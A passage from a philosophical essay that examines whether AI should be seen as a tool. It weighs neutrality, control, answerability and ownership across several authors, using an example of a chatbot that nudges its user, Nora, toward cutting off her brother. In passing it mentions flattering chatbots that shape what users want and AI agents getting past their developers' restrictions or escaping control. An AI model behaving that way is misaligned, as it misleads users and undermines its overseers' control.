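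For this reason they think that Bryson conceded too much when she called robots slaves, a word she has since dropped. Only someone who can be dehumanised can be a slave, so anyone who calls a robot a slave has already imagined it as human. They compare the robot's owner to the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed that they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. The stranger was an actor and came to no harm, yet one participant was so afraid of having killed him that he checked the death notices in the local newspaper. Similarly, someone who treats a robot as a slave might come to see herself as a slave owner, even though the robot, like the actor, would not be a victim. The parallel is loose, since Milgram's participants thought the screams were real, while most owners know that their robot is a machine.

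Birhane and van Dijk's main argument also proves less than they claim. A guide dog does much of what a cane does and affects its owner's life at least as deeply, but its owner owes it food, rest and kindness. A mediator can therefore also be a moral patient. Birhane and van Dijk would agree about the dog, because they count animals among the beings that could have rights. To treat robots differently, they need the further claim that a dog has a living body and experiences of its own, while a robot has neither. Mediation shows only that influence alone gives a thing no moral claims, so Nora owes her chatbot nothing merely for changing how she saw Daniel.

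Birhane and van Dijk also want ethicists to spend less time on the rights of robots. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, described being trapped in the road because a delivery robot was blocking her way onto the pavement. A company had put the robot there to make money, and Birhane and van Dijk write that debating its right to be there is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". They hold companies, engineers, policymakers and the public responsible for such harm, and say that machines cannot be blamed. So they keep the answerability claim and the part of the ownership claim that nobody owes the machine anything, but they plainly reject neutrality and passivity.

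### Control without full predictability

The most influential recent statement of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). Arvind Narayanan also worked with Bryson on the study of word statistics. *AI as Normal Technology* calls AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". It also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be small. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

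Their argument does not require AI to be neutral or passive. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that powerful technologies have social effects that nobody can predict from the technology alone. Two of their examples are AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots have done. Nora's estrangement from Daniel is the sort of effect they expect. They think harm arises when people deploy a system, not when developers create it, so they would look for remedies in deployment. The company could, for instance, change how the product handles family quarrels or monitor complaints about it.

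They do keep a version of the control claim. They hold that people can limit what a system does, even if its goals are not quite what people wanted, but not that people can trace everything it does to somebody's intention. They add that limiting it does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* calls that belief "deeply wrong". It is the part of their position that events could most easily undermine, because it loses support every time an AI agent gets past its developer's restrictions.

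### Tools, agents and libraries

Other recent defenders argue that AI is a tool because it is not an agent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in an interview that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which machines cannot currently do. She does not think AI is neutral, and approvingly quotes the view that it is "a bearer of ideologies". She also fears that people who depend on it may lose some of their autonomy. She therefore treats AI's passivity as a goal, with people using AI to pursue their own purposes. Nora's evenings with the chatbot are an example of how this can fail.

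Even if Margaryan is right that AI is not an agent, it does not follow that AI is a tool, since some things, such as glaciers, are neither. Harari seems to use "agent" to mean something that makes decisions, while Margaryan seems to mean something much closer to a person. Schmitz and Bryson call something between the two an "ordinary" agent, which acts but has no moral status. Someone could describe Nora's chatbot that way and still hold only the company accountable.

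Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, defends the word "tool" for a different reason: calling AI a collaborator gives it credit for other people's work. He tells the story of Antoine, an enslaved gardener in Louisiana who developed a pecan with a shell thin enough to crack by hand. A later owner of the plantation entered the nuts in an exhibition in 1876, and they won an award. Sarkar sees the people who label training data, often for very low pay, in a position similar to Antoine's. His argument extends answerability from blame to credit. But the word "tool" alone does little to get the labellers credit, because, as Sarkar himself describes it, people usually divide the credit for what a tool produces between its maker and its user, such as a blacksmith and a sculptor.

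Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans also deny that large models are best seen as agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they argue that such models let people use information that others have accumulated. They liken the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies rather than to a simple tool such as a hammer. Shalizi (2025) explains that a cultural technology changes the way ideas pass from one mind to another, and considers language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call it a category error to think of these models as self-motivated agents in the making.

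If they are right, Nora felt as if she were consulting a friend but was consulting something more like a library of what strangers have written about difficult relatives. People who are happy with their brothers seldom post about them, which might explain why the chatbot's answers are slanted the same way for everybody.

The comparison with markets counts against the control claim. No one person sets the price of bread, and a market can produce results that no trader wants. The comparison also fits poorly with ownership. A company can own a model as a publisher owns a printing press, but nobody owns the market or the English language. "Information retrieval" describes Nora's chatbot better than it describes a system that a company allows to send emails and spend money by itself. Bureaucracies also do more than store information; for example, they demand taxes.

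### Are the values in the program or around it?

Johnson has revised her position in work with the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio. In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values* (2024), they agree with Pitt that there are no values in computer code. Unlike him, they think people have good reasons to attribute values to the whole sociotechnical system, which includes the people who design it, use it and live with its effects.

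One of Johnson and Verdicchio's examples is a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisement was gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it on a social network. The network auctioned the chance to show each user an advertisement. Companies with products to sell bid more for young women, so it cost more to show them the job advertisement, and a program designed to save money showed it to more men. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias came from the code together with the auction, the advertisers and common ideas about what women buy, not from the code alone.

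They make the same point about the Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down incoming missiles. If Hamas found a way past it, the same software would no longer protect the people it was meant to protect. They infer that "defending Israeli lives" was never a value in the software. People also attribute different values to the system depending on how it affects them. Nora's chatbot could divide opinion similarly, because a charity that helps people leave violent families might think it admirably protective.

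A program may still carry some of a bias even though, as they rightly say, effects depend on surroundings and rewriting the program will not always remove the bias. Similarly, arsenic is poisonous only because of what it does to bodies, yet a chemist can detect it in a bottle. Suppose Nora told the same story to two chatbots and only one advised her to cut Daniel off. Nora, her brother and their society would be the same in both cases, so the difference would have to come from the chatbots. The two could even run identical code and differ only in the numerical settings that training produced, which are easy to overlook when code is contrasted with society.

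### How each version meets the objections

Some entries in this table are inferences from a position, since not every author discusses all three objections.

| Version | AI favours some values | AI does things nobody intended | AI changes what its users want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong neutrality (Pitt) | Denies it, because only people have values | Can accept it | Can accept influence, but the user still chooses |
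| Weak neutrality (Peterson and Spahn) | Allows only that an artefact can affect how people should judge an act | Accepts it | Accepts influence, but calls the designer the active party |
| Johnson (2006) | Accepts it and traces the values to people | Accepts it as a risk that people took | Can accept it as part of what the system contributes |
| Bryson | Accepts it as a fault for which the maker answers | Accepts it, but builders must know that the machine has no moral claims | Accepts it and wants builders to limit it |
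| Narayanan and Kapoor | Can accept it | Accepts it, but expects people to keep control | Accepts it |
| Farrell and colleagues | Can accept it, since models pass on what people have written | Can accept it, as with markets | Can accept it, as with print |
| Margaryan | Accepts it | Can accept it while people stay in charge | Accepts it as a danger |
| Johnson and Verdicchio | Attributes the values to the whole system | Accepts it | Accepts it, since technology and society shape each other |
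| Birhane and van Dijk | Accepts it | Can accept it, and holds people responsible | Accepts it and starts from it |

Only Pitt has to reject one of the objections outright. Several of the others have the most difficulty with emergent behaviour. Bryson has to assume that builders understand their systems well enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor have to assume that people can restrain those systems. Evidence of bias or persuasion would weaken these positions much less than evidence that developers had lost control.

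In practice, the versions differ in where Nora would look for help. Pitt would send her to the people whose values shaped the advice, most of whom she could never identify. Bryson would send her directly to the company. Margaryan would remind her that she was supposed to be in charge. Johnson and Verdicchio would tell the company to examine its users and its market as well as its software, which is sensible but could take years.

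### Is it instrumentalism in name only?

Someone who no longer claims that AI is neutral, controlled and passive may seem to have given up the tool view and kept only the word "tool". Narayanan and Kapoor give this complaint some support when they admit in their guide that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological", and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Gunkel makes the opposite complaint about Johnson's theory, which he thinks is too much like the old instrumentalism.

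The complaint is correct as a point about words. If the chatbot changed what Nora wanted, it was more than a means to her ends, and a defender who accepts this should stop calling it only a means. Schmitz and Bryson in effect do this when they call the choice between a tool and something "more than a tool" a false dichotomy. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, also looks for a position between "naïve instrumentalism" and "uncritical posthumanism", though he does not side with Bryson. Evidently, one can give up the simple view of tools without treating robots as fellow persons.

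After these concessions, the tool view is a claim about people, that they must answer for AI systems and may own these systems without owing them anything. The claim still has substance because it rules out a good deal. The company may not tell Daniel that the chatbot made its own decision. A government may not make the chatbot a legal person so that the company can avoid paying him. If Nora asks the company to delete her conversations, it may not refuse on the ground that the chatbot would lose its memories of her. Bryson would add that nobody may build a machine with moral claims and sell it.

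The view also restricts how institutions use AI. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because nobody is sure whether a person or a machine decided. They argue that using AI never makes ethics sinks inevitable, and that whoever designed the institution and the technology is at fault for them. To prevent ethics sinks, they would require a public office to maintain clear lines of human accountability and make sure staff can check whether the system is working. In their view, the office should not introduce AI where it would weaken the office's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability.

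This version of the tool view is not a tautology, because it rules out proposals that serious people have made. The European Parliament once wanted to consider electronic persons, and Salib and Goldstein want some future AI systems to be able to own property and go to court.

### What would count against it?

The answerability claim would be hard to defend if a system could answer for itself. The system would have to understand what it had done to Daniel, give its real reasons and change its conduct because it accepted the criticism. Its owner would also have to be unable to remove that response with an update. An apology from Nora's chatbot would not be enough, because a supportive chatbot will apologise for almost anything.

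Evidence that a system was a moral patient would count against the ownership claim, but philosophers disagree about what the evidence would have to show. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (Shepherd, 2024) reports that many think consciousness matters morally because some experiences feel good or bad. Others think any conscious experience can matter, and few think a being could matter for its own sake with no consciousness at all. A system that suffered would therefore defeat the claim on most views, while one that was aware of colours and sounds but indifferent to everything would defeat it only on some.

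Wasserziehr (2025), in *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate*, warns that the word "conscious" is ambiguous when people apply it to something that is not alive. Researchers could correctly call a chatbot conscious, in some sense of the word, without having found anything that people owe consideration. A defender of ownership should therefore say in advance which kind of experience would change her mind.

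To have rights, Birhane and van Dijk argue, a machine would need a lived, bodily existence like that of a human being or an animal, and they doubt that any machine will ever have one. They add that even if they are wrong, their disbelief does less harm than other people's optimism, because talk of robot rights distracts from people whom AI already hurts. But this comparison leaves out the harm to robots, which would also have to count if some future robot could suffer and nobody believed it.

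Other findings would count against only particular versions of the tool view. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it does, their forecast is wrong and governments have a stronger reason to restrict such systems, but the systems would still be products. In the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a commenter reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would affect estimates of how soon AI will transform the economy, but it would not show that the assistant could take blame or that anyone owed it anything.

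A lasting loss of control would do more damage to the tool view, because people could no longer use the system as a tool. But those who built and released it would still have to answer for doing so.
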